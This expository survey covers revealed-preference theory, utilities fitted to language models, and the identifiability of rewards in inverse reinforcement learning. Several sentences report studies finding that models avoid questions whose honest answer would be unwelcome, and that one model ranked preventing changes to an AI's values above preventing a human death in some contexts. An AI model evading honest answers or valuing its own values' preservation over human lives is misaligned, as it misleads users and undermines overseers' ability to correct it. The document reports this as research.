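Critics also argue that if a preference for coffee is just a pattern of buying coffee, it can't cause the purchases or explain them. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) rejects the theory's recent revival after examining attempts to answer both arguments and the claim that the theory has no workable rival. The dispute matters in practice when someone wants to predict what Franz will do after he hears about the office coffee machine, because that requires separating his tastes from his beliefs.

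### Preferences that depend on the question

Sen and Hausman assume that a person has a preference that their choices may not show. Some psychological evidence suggests that people often form a preference only when asked, and that the wording of the question affects which preference they form. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the results in lives saved, 72 percent chose the program certain to save 200 over a gamble with the same average result. When they described the same results in deaths, only 22 percent chose the certain option.

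Two ways of asking can give different results even when preferences are the same. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) collects experiments that measured the same preference through a single choice and through a valuation task. In one of them, 77 percent of 81 people favored an option in the single choice, but only 55 percent of 355 did in the valuation. Carelessness could explain the gap, because if people make more mistakes in the longer task, the measured share moves toward one half. Such mistakes can't move a share from 72 percent past one half to 22 percent, however, so Tversky and Kahneman's result needs another explanation.

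People paid to rate AI outputs show similar effects. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines harm ratings for pairs of requests for the same thing in different words, such as "ignoring alarms" in one and "suppressing shutdown mechanisms" in the other. It treats the differences in ratings as direct evidence that annotators form their judgments on the spot. This inference may be premature, since a rater could reasonably take different wording as a sign of different intentions.

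If preferences depend on the question, there is no single utility to identify. Let $U_f$ be the utility that fits a person's answers under wording $f$. If an analyst assumes one utility and no errors, no utility will fit the answers to both wordings, so the identified set is empty. An analyst who allows for noise will always get an estimate, but it will blend the different $U_f$ in proportions that depend on how often the survey used each wording. Adding respondents will make the estimate more precise, but it still won't represent anyone's preferences.

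Behavioral economists often respond by trying to recover what the person would choose without the distortion. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* objects that they imagine a rational agent inside a psychological shell and take that agent's rationality for granted. If a diner picks whichever of two desserts is at the front of the counter, there may be no fact about which one the diner would pick if neither were in front.

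Some uses don't need such a fact. A cafeteria that always puts the fruit first can forecast its fruit sales from past sales, and the forecast will hold as long as the counter stays the same. In terms of the test for safe use, the answer the cafeteria needs depends only on $U_f$ for one $f$. But a stable summary of past choices isn't enough to determine which arrangement is better for the diner.

### Utilities fitted to language models

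Researchers now fit utilities to the choices of language models. In the best-known attempt, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or a ten percent fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. A model had to answer "A" or "B". They generally asked each question ten times, swapped the order of the options, and fitted a Thurstonian model to the results.

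More capable models had more consistent preferences. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. The fitted utilities also became better at predicting choices left out of the fitting. When the largest models answered open-ended questions, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in the models "in a meaningful sense".

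Their most striking results are exchange rates. For each good $X$, such as lives saved in one country, they fitted a curve to the utility of $N$ units,

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X,$$

and solved for quantities of two goods with equal utility. OpenAI's GPT-4o, by this calculation, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. An exchange rate of this kind is a point of indifference, so it doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities. It is very sensitive to small changes in the fit, however. If two curves have the same slope $a$, the rate is $e^{\Delta b / a}$, where $\Delta b$ is the distance between them. With a slope of 0.5, a distance of 1.15 gives a rate of ten to one, and a distance of 0.8 gives only five to one.

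Forcing a choice assumes that the model has a preference. Models with no clear preference between two options often give the same letter, "A" or "B", even when the options are swapped. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference and average over the two orders, which turns such answers into an even split. Averaging gave much better predictions of held-back choices, which supports the method, but a meaningless habit of answering "A" would cancel out in the same way.

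*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested GPT-4o on two rating scales. GPT-4o valued lives in different countries equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, but its answers ranked the countries on a four-point scale without the midpoint. Both results are consistent with either a real but weak bias that doesn't show when a neutral answer is available, or a bias that appears only because the question forces a choice.

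### New wordings and new contexts

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities they inferred depended on the prompt. They translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabeled the options, and placed the questions after long software logs. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. But these changes don't alter what a question emphasizes, whereas changing lives saved to deaths does.

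*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) asks language models for advice on high-stakes decisions, describing identical risks as either gains or losses. In a conversational version of the test, repeating the same prompt changed the advice in about 7 percent of comparisons, while switching between gains and losses changed it in about 34 percent. Random variation between runs accounts for only a small part of the 34 percent.

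The surrounding task also affects a model's choices. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested the choices of five models with no context and while they wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. A preliminary experiment on how one model ranks countries compared switching contexts with paraphrasing. Switching contexts produced a statistically significant change in 37 percent of tests, paraphrasing in 10 percent and a change in sampling randomness in 5 percent, about what chance alone would give. Mazeika and colleagues were therefore largely right about paraphrasing, but switching contexts is a more demanding test.

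Trhlik and colleagues then fitted utilities to 50 outcomes in each context. The overall ranking was very similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but an average of 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The changes were largest for human lives, animals and the model's own preservation. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did not do this for any region when it had no context or was writing a news article or Reddit post.

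Trhlik and colleagues also report that, across the contexts, the highest ratio of two outcomes' utilities was typically 2.47 times the lowest. This figure should be read more cautiously than the changes in rank, because a ratio of utilities depends on where the zero is, which they set by giving "no change" a utility of zero. Utilities of 2 and 1 have a ratio of 2, but if the zero were one unit lower, they would be 3 and 2, with a ratio of 1.5. Noise alone would also make the highest of five estimates exceed the lowest. The value of a human life, measured against a fixed sum of money, varied by a factor of about 1.9.

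It is also uncertain whether the model's preferences change between contexts or only its guess about what a teacher or a Reddit reader wants to see. Trhlik and colleagues do not resolve this. Forecasting the model's choices in school essays doesn't require an answer, provided the data come from school essays.

### From answers to actions

The answers in these experiments have no consequences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses economists' distinction between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which they show through their actions. It predicts that the two will diverge in language models, as they do in people.

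*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether fitted utilities affect how well a model works. The utilities fitted for seven models predicted 94.4 percent of held-back choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without seeing the promise.

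Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since work done after a direct appeal for more effort won 76.8 percent. The promises also affected quality when the sponsor's cause was plainly harmful, and that work won only 40.5 percent of comparisons against work with no promised cause. The models may not have believed that a sponsor existed, but that would not explain why harmful causes had an effect. The fitted utilities predict further choices of the same kind very well, but they did not predict effort in this experiment.

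Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found more consistent preferences when choices had consequences. They gave 20 models pairs of tasks and made each model carry out the one it picked. As in *Utility Engineering*, more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. They also chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking.

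Wang and colleagues define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another and make no claim about what underlies it. Under that definition, their scores can help a developer forecast which jobs an AI agent will take when given a choice. The scores don't show whether the agent will do the other jobs badly. Finding that out would require an experiment like Zhou and Ackerman's.

Estimating one utility function for many settings requires combining several kinds of choice. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses fifteen economic tests to estimate how much models care about other people and the environment, because no single test identifies every parameter. Pooling the tests assumes that the same utility function governs choices in all of them. The study tests that assumption by comparing the result with preferences inferred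 from strategic games.

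## Rewards inferred from sequences of actions

A utility fitted to single choices does not account for their later effects. An agent that acts over time cares about where an action leads as well as its immediate reward, but an observer sees only the action. For example, a driver who takes a slow road may enjoy the scenery, or may just want to reach the bridge at the end of it.

### One problem, found twice

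Harold Zurcher managed maintenance for the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin. For each bus, he repeatedly had to decide whether to keep the engine or replace it. Running costs rise with mileage, while a new engine costs a large sum at once and resets the mileage to zero. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) estimated these costs from Zurcher's decisions. Rust's "nested fixed point" algorithm starts from a guess at the costs, computes how a manager facing them would act, compares the result with Zurcher's actual decisions and improves the guess. Economists call this kind of modeling dynamic discrete choice.

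Computer scientists came to the same problem from reinforcement learning. There, a designer supplies a reward function and a machine learns a policy that earns as much reward as possible. A good reward function for scrambling an egg is hard to write down, but a cook can easily demonstrate the task. Ng and Russell therefore asked how to work backward from optimal behavior to the reward function in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

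People don't always act the same way in the same state, and the two fields explain this differently. Rust assumed that Zurcher knew things about each bus that the records leave out, and treated them as random shocks to the payoff of each option. Later work on inverse reinforcement learning gives the agent a bonus for being unpredictable. As Rawat and Rust show, both explanations lead to the same formula under standard assumptions. It is known as softmax:

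$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

with

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}.$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward and $\beta$ is the economists' symbol for the discount factor $\gamma$. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. As in random-utility models, the size of the noise sets the unit of reward.

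### What the choices reveal

Suppose an agent starts in state A. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and leads to state B, while action 2 gives a reward of 0 and leads to state C. B and C are absorbing, so the agent stays there forever with nothing to decide, and they give no reward. The discount factor is 0.9. The values of actions 1 and 2 in A are 1 and 0, so the agent takes action 1 with probability $e/(e+1)$, or about 0.73.

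An observer who doesn't know the rewards can divide one softmax probability by another. The denominators cancel, which leaves

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b).$$

In state A this is $\log(0.73/0.27) = 1$, so action 1 is worth one unit more than action 2. The observer can't tell whether the two values are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. Similarly, Zurcher's decisions contain no information about his mechanics' wages if the city pays those wages whether or not the mechanics replace an engine. The observer also can't tell how much of the one-unit difference comes immediately and how much later.

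An agent that never made mistakes would reveal even less about its rewards. It would take action 1 every time, whether the reward for it was 1 or 1,000. A reward of zero everywhere would also fit its behavior, just as a constant utility fits any record of purchases. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the fitting reward that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule selects a single reward by convention, since the observed behavior doesn't favor it over the others that fit.

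### The logarithm of the policy

One estimate fits any softmax agent perfectly and requires no knowledge of where actions lead:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

To see why this reward fits the observed policy, suppose that every state has a value of zero under it. The action values are then $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. Their exponentials are the policy's probabilities, which add up to one. Each state's value is the logarithm of that sum, which is zero, as supposed. Applying softmax to these action values gives the observed policy.

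In the example, the estimated reward is $-0.31$ for action 1, $-1.31$ for action 2 and zero in B and C. The true reward is 1 for action 1 and zero elsewhere. If action 1 led back to A instead of to B, an agent with the true reward could collect it repeatedly and would take action 1 more than 99.99 percent of the time. The estimate would still predict 73 percent.

The log policy, treated as a reward, would predict 73 percent wherever the actions led, because the argument for its perfect fit does not depend on the transition law. An analyst who uses it as the reward will always conclude that changing the consequences of actions leaves behavior unchanged. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this an "entangled" reward. In their experiments, agents trained on it after the environment changed mimicked the expert's old behavior,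 even where that no longer worked.

Van der Laan and colleagues showed earlier that the log policy can still rank policies correctly as long as the transition law and discount factor stay the same.

### All the rewards that fit

The log policy belongs to a large family. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s') \mid s,a].$$

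Suppose that this raises the value of each state by $\Phi(s)$. The new action value is then

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \tilde r(s,a) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') + \Phi(s') \mid s,a] = Q(s,a) + \Phi(s).$$

The terms in $\Phi(s')$ cancel, so every action in state $s$ gains the same amount. The softmax probabilities therefore stay the same, and the value of the state rises by $\Phi(s)$, as supposed. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described this change in 1999 as potential-based shaping. Designers use it to speed up training because it can give a machine early hints without changing which policy is best.

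In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that this family is the whole identified set for a softmax agent when the transition law and discount factor are known. The family has one free number, $\Phi(s)$, for each state. Setting $\Phi(s) = -V(s)$ gives the log policy as the reward.

In the example, let $\Phi(B) = 10$ and let $\Phi$ be zero elsewhere. Action 1 now gives a reward of $1 - 0.9 \times 10 = -8$, and each step in B gives $10 - 0.9 \times 10 = 1$, so the agent takes an immediate loss to enter B and then receives a positive reward at every step forever. Those later rewards are worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ on arrival and 9 when the agent chooses, so action 1 still has a value of $-8 + 9 = 1$. Action 2 still has a value of zero, so the agent still takes action 1 with probability 0.73.

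If the destinations are swapped, so that action 1 leads to C and action 2 leads to B, an agent with the true reward still takes action 1 73 percent of the time, because it likes that action for its own sake. Under the investment reward, action 1 gives a reward of −8 and nothing later, while action 2 gives 0 immediately and later rewards worth 9. Action 2 is therefore better by 17 units, and the agent would take action 1 about once in 24 million choices.

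### Anchors

A researcher who knows the reward of one action in each state can recover all the others. econirl's *Identification and Anchors*, part of the documentation for a software package, sets out the steps. Call the known action $a_0$ and its reward $r_0(s)$. The softmax formula implies that $Q(s,a_0) = V(s) + \log \pi(a_0 \mid s)$. Combining this with the definition of $Q$ gives

$$V(s) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a_0] = r_0(s) - \log \pi(a_0 \mid s).$$

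Everything here except $V$ is known, and because $\beta$ is less than one, only one $V$ satisfies the equation in every state. The other rewards follow from

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a].$$

Suppose the researcher correctly sets the reward to zero for action 2 in A and for staying in B or C. Then B and C have a value of zero, A has a value of $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$, and the reward of action 1 is $-0.31 + 1.31 = 1$, which is correct. If the researcher wrongly sets the reward for staying in B to 1, the value of B becomes 10 and the reward of action 1 becomes $-0.31 + 1.31 - 9 = -8$. This is the investment reward, and it fits the choices as well as the correct reward does.

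So an anchor has to be justified by something other than the choices. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people who read fiction in installments. A reader who quits a story gets nothing more from it, so it is reasonable to set the payoff of quitting to zero, though less so if readers' alternatives are sometimes much more attractive. According to Rawat and Rust, the study's model used data only from the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how readers in the experiment would change their behavior. This supports the whole model, including its anchor, in a way that a good fit to the original reading records could not.

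A researcher may also be able to measure an anchor. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the average reward in each state under some reference policy is a sufficient anchor, even if no single action's reward is known. That average could come from a separate dataset that records rewards directly.

### Watching the agent somewhere else

The swapped world suggests another remedy, which is to observe the same agent under a second transition law. For a general $\Phi$, the difference between the two action values after the swap is

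$$1 - 1.8\,[\Phi(B) - \Phi(C)].$$

If the agent still takes action 1 with probability 0.73, the difference must still be 1, so $\Phi(B)$ and $\Phi(C)$ are equal. This rules out the investment reward. Changing the discount factor can also help. The table shows the probability of action 1 under four rewards that fit the original world equally well.

| Reward | Original world | Destinations swapped | Original world, discount factor 0.5 |
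|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for action 1 (true) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| −8 for action 1, then 1 per step in B | 0.73 | 0.00000004 | 0.0009 |
| 0.11 per step in B, nothing for either action | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Logarithm of the policy | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

An observer still can't distinguish the true reward from the log policy because they differ only in $\Phi(A)$, and the agent never returns to A. Distinguishing them requires a world in which some action leads back to A. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that observing an agent under two sufficiently different transition laws, or two different discount factors, can identify the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) extends the analysis to three observed experts. It also shows, as Rawat and Rust report, that an observer can sometimes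 predict behavior in a new environment without fully identifying the reward.

These results assume that the reward stays the same across settings. If the experts are different people, they must all want the same things. Each expert must also understand the setting well enough to respond to it. For example, a driver using last year's map will seem to want to go wherever the old route leads, even if they are trying to get somewhere else.

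The settings must also differ by enough to measure. Suppose the second world swaps the destinations only 1 percent of the time. The investment reward then gives action 1 a probability of 69.4 percent, against 73.1 percent under the true reward, and an observer can distinguish the two rewards with several hundred choices. If the swap happens 0.1 percent of the time, the probabilities are 72.8 and 73.1 percent, and the observer needs about a hundred times as many choices. The reward is identified in both cases, but the data contain much less information about it in the second.

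Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, found this problem in airline data when they studied how Southwest's presence affects American's payoffs. Southwest was active in 95.4 percent of the route-quarters they examined, so they rarely observed American without it. Among the effects of this kind that were identified, even the best-measured had an interval 52.7 units wide, while American's observed behavior covered a range of only 8.9. Shrinking the interval to that range would take about 35 times as much information. Liu and Lin also prove that when payoffs are unrestricted, changes in a rival's behavior can't replace a second transition law, because the shaping ambiguity remains no matter how many such changes there are.

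### Rewards that depend only on the state

Often the observer has only one environment and no convincing anchor. For such cases, Fu and colleagues proposed restricting the reward to depend on the state but not the action. A shaped reward usually violates this restriction, because its last term, $\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s') \mid s,a]$, changes with the action whenever different actions lead to states with different $\Phi$.

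Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains two systems against each other. A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's steps from those of a learner, while the learner trains to make its steps look like the expert's. The classifier scores a step from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \beta h(s') - h(s).$$

Here $g$ is the estimated reward and $h$ is a learned version of $\Phi$. After ideal training, $f$ equals the logarithm of the expert's policy, so a classifier with a single unrestricted $f$ would just learn the entangled reward. Because $g$ depends only on the current state, any term that depends on the next state has to go into $h$. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ then equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic and the environment meets a further technical condition.

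The best-known test of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) uses a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. AIRL learned a reward from demonstrations of a healthy ant running forward, and an ant with two disabled legs was then trained on that reward. The damaged ant learned a new crawling gait, whereas a policy copied from the healthy ant failed completely in the damaged body. Running forward is a goal about the ant's position and speed, so a reward that depends only on the state suits it well.

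The result has been hard to reproduce in full. *f-IRL* (2020) repeated the test with 16 demonstrations and the original environment code. Its own method also produced an ant that crawled forward, using the disabled legs as supports, but its runs of AIRL performed worse than Fu and colleagues had reported.

The state-only assumption fails in the example with A, B and C, because the true reward is for an action. A state-only reward can still fit the original world by assigning 0.11 per step in B, as in the third row of the table. After the swap, it gives action 1 a probability of 0.27, while the true probability is 0.73. If the agent did want to reach B, 0.27 would be right. The observer wanted to learn from the data whether the agent values the action or the state it leads to, but the assumption fixes the answer in advance.

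Rawat and Rust note that economic payoffs usually depend on actions, since buying, quitting and replacing an engine all have direct costs. Lee, Sudhir and Wang therefore combined AIRL with their anchor on quitting, so that the reward for reading an episode could depend on the action.

### Imitation and transfer

Imitation needs none of these assumptions. If a developer wants a machine to act like an expert in the expert's own environment, every reward in the family leads to the same policy, and the developer can also copy the policy directly. Fu and colleagues found that AIRL did about as well as a leading imitation method when nothing changed between training and testing, and did better only when the environment changed.

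Some of the largest successes of inverse reinforcement learning are close to imitation. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues fitted a reward to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Rawat and Rust report that the model correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of held-out paths. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) worked at a much larger scale, with 110 million trips and a reward function of 360 million parameters. To make this feasible, they compressed the road network and split the computation by region. They also found that planners that always take the best route need less computation but are less robust than planners that allow for randomness. Their algorithm therefore has an adjustable planning horizon that lets them trade computation against robustness. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent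 worldwide.

Google can recommend good routes on existing roads without knowing whether drivers take the slow road for the scenery or for the bridge. It can also predict what they will do when a road closes, as long as the remaining roads lead where they did before. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that every reward in the family gives the same prediction when options are removed in this way. But if the city moves the bridge, drivers who wanted the bridge will leave the slow road, and those who liked the scenery will stay. The gain in route quality is strong evidence that the fitted reward predicts well on today's roads, but very weak evidence about whether drivers want the scenery or the bridge.

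A self-driving car faces the harder problem when it moves to a place where traffic behaves differently. Rawat and Rust warn that a car may drive well in the city where its reward was learned and fail in the countryside. They also cite a 2024 study by Zhuang and colleagues in which learned rewards guided cars well in scenarios missing from the training data. Transfer can therefore work when the assumptions are roughly right.

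### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Much recent work, including several examples surveyed by Rawat and Rust, makes these methods faster or more precise. Oğuz and Bray (2026) avoid solving the agent's whole decision problem for each new guess at the reward, and report speedups of up to a thousandfold. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) estimate long-run values directly from observed transitions, without a model of the environment, but they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. GLADIUS, by Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), drops that assumption. It trains one neural network to estimate $Q(s,a)$ and another to estimate the expected value of the next state, then subtracts the discounted second estimate from the first to get the reward. It still needs an anchor, because without one, two networks that fit the choices perfectly could imply any reward in the family.

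Van der Laan and colleagues (2026) add confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the reward, while allowing flexible machine-learning models of the policy and the transitions. These intervals do not account for the possibility that the anchor is wrong.

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the transfer of a reward from one environment to another. The obvious method is to estimate the reward from the expert, then treat it as known and find a good policy for the new environment. Any error in the estimated reward then affects the choice of policy. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, which removes the leading effect of that error.

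The joint method was tested in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations, using "no treatment" as the anchor. With 2,500 expert episodes, it cut the average squared error in the estimated values of patient states from 83.4 to 6.7. The decisions improved much less, with their shortfall from the best possible policy falling from 0.171 to 0.168.

A variant of the joint method started from the two-stage solution and then corrected it. Its recovered reward had a squared error of 18.6, against 5.6 for the two-stage method, because its estimate of the value of giving no treatment was wrong and every other reward is measured from that baseline. But it predicted values in the new environment far better than the two-stage method did, and its decisions were as good as those of the full joint method. All of these errors are measured against the reward that the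 anchor selects, so the experiment tests how well the methods estimate and use that reward. Whether "no treatment" is the right anchor for real doctors is a medical question that can't be settled with the simulator.

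## Separating preferences from beliefs and mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that an agent knows what its actions will lead to and tends to choose the better ones. But people are often misinformed and do things they later regret. An observer who drops the assumption has to infer what a person wants, what they believe and how well they act on both, all from the same behavior.

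### A call at the poker table

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a poker hand. Alice holds two kings, which give her a full house with the cards on the table. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so the hand ends and the winner takes the money. She may have called because she wants the money and trusts the odds, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens.

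Let $x$ be the value to Alice of winning, $-x$ the value of losing and $P$ the chance of winning as she sees it. If folding is worth zero, calling is worth

$$(2P - 1)\,x.$$

Suppose an observer learns that this number is 0.6. Alice may value a win at 1 and put her chances at 80 percent, value it at 3 and put them at 60 percent, or value it at −1 and put them at 20 percent. The observer has learned the product of a preference and a belief, and can't work out either one without knowing the other.

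Economists often avoid this problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Without such an assumption, Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns in a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, made up of the discount factor, the rewards and the beliefs about where actions lead. The policy provides only 10 numbers from which to infer them.

Armstrong and Mindermann add that an observer might look at how Alice decides. She wants the money if she computes her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they exceed one half, but she wants Bob if she computes them from his manner and calls when they are below one half. This helps only if the observer can tell which quantities in her head represent the cards, Bob and her chances.

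### Any reward fits some planner

Mistakes make the problem worse. Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer every advantage by supposing that the observer already knows the environment and the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Further observation therefore can't help. They call whatever turns a person's reward into a policy a planner. It contains all of the person's skill and all of their biases. A planner $p$ and a reward $R$ explain the policy $\pi$ if

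$$p(R) = \pi.$$

If a planner can be any function from rewards to policies, one possible planner produces the observed policy $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Behavior alone therefore can't rule out any reward. The table applies this argument to someone who smokes every day.

| Planner | Reward | What the smoker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly sensible, but weak against temptation | Higher for not smoking | To quit |
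| Fully rational | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Every cigarette |
| Fully anti-rational, always picking the worst action | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | To avoid every cigarette |
| Indifferent to reward | 0 everywhere | Nothing |

Any pair also has a mirror image. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with a reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

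$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

The mirror image of the first row is a person who wants to go on smoking and mostly acts against their own wishes.

Whatever policy a machine uses to help this person, some possible reward makes its loss at least half as large as the worst loss any policy could cause. Suppose the machine must choose between two options, each worth between −1 and 1 to the person. Picking either one outright could leave the person 2 worse off than the other would. Tossing a coin lowers the worst expected loss to 1, and no other rule does better.

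### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists who face too many explanations usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity $K$ of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running a planner on a reward gives the policy, so a pair that fits can't be much simpler than the policy itself:

$$K(\pi) \le K(p,R) + c_1.$$

A short program can also turn the policy into the indifferent pair, by wrapping the policy in a planner that ignores its input and adding a reward of zero. Writing $p_\pi$ for that planner,

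$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + c_2 \le K(p,R) + c_1 + c_2.$$

The indifferent pair is therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits, and much the same argument applies to the rational and anti-rational pairs. Reversing both signs in the intended pair also takes very little code, so the reversed pair is about as complex as the intended one, and we can't use simplicity to determine whether the smoker wants to quit or to continue.

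Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is much more complex than the other three in the table, because it has to contain facts about human error that the policy does not. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and seem to affect it more for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify how much of each price is due to error. Even if this conjecture is false, simplicity fails to select the intended pair.

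The proofs require a programming language in which these basic operations are short, because an artificial language could give the intended pair a one-character name. Constant differences in code length also matter. A common version of the preference for simplicity halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of code, so a 20-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of about a million. But the argument gives no reason to expect the difference to favor the intended pair, and "minimize" takes no more code than "maximize".

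Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalizing slow programs still leaves the indifferent pair among the simplest. Penalizing only complex rewards favors a reward of zero, and penalizing only complex planners favors the fully rational planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three, but a hybrid could still use the indifferent pair in some states and the rational pair in the others.

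### What people know about each other's errors

Most people easily understand the situation of a smoker who is trying to quit. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, point out that people routinely infer the beliefs, goals and desires of others, and that psychologists have built computer models of this inference. If people can separate wants from errors, a programmer could supply what people know about typical errors as an assumption.

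Armstrong and Mindermann agree. Their argument applies to human observers too, so they conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as a sensible choice, and that people did not learn these from observation alone. The reply therefore does not refute the theorem but makes it less alarming, because the theorem applies only to a learner with no such assumptions.

How much this helps depends on how much people agree. Hardly anyone would accept the anti-rational or indifferent accounts of the smoker, so an assumption that excludes them is fairly safe. People agree much less about how large a particular error is, or whether it is an error at all. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In a 1974 experiment, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle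 about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer.

Psychology can't yet settle such questions in general. Ho and Griffiths say engineers often ask them for the latest model of human behavior, and they have to reply that none is ready to use. Researchers have documented many biases in particular situations, but it is hard to know which one will dominate in a new situation. Neural networks trained on choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles predict such choices better than existing psychological theories do, but they can do this without separating what people want from the errors they make.

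Asking the smoker is sensible, but to use the answer, the observer has to assume that people usually mean what they say. Saying "I want to quit" is one more piece of behavior, and it would also be consistent with the person always saying the opposite of what they want.

### Modeling particular mistakes

A researcher who is willing to name the likely errors can build them into the behavioral model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ steps away has its value multiplied by

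$$\frac{1}{1 + kd}.$$

With $k = 1$ and time measured in days, a person takes 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow, because the 110 is worth only 55 to them now. But the same person prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30, and will switch to the 100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

In Evans and colleagues' experiments, a person walks around a small grid of streets looking for lunch. The shortest way to a vegetarian cafe leads past a donut shop. Suppose a donut gives 10 units of pleasure on arrival and 10 of regret one step later, while the cafe gives 2 units of pleasure on arrival and 6 one step later. At the start, the donut shop is three steps away and the cafe five. With $k = 1$, the donut is worth 0.5 and the cafe 1.2, so the walker sets out for the cafe. At the door of the donut shop, the values are 5 and 2.2, so the walker goes in. A naive walker doesn't foresee this change, but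 a sophisticated one does and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

An observer who assumes that choices are noisy but unbiased will conclude that the naive walker prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues instead computed the probability of many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discounting and noise, given the route. From the naive route, they inferred either that the walker's choices were very noisy or that the walker prefers the cafe, but not by enough to make the donut unappealing. If the long route passes a closed noodle shop, another explanation is that the walker wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

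They compared these inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people saw evidence that the walker preferred the cafe, then rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the route. In another, people without such evidence wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, as the model predicted.

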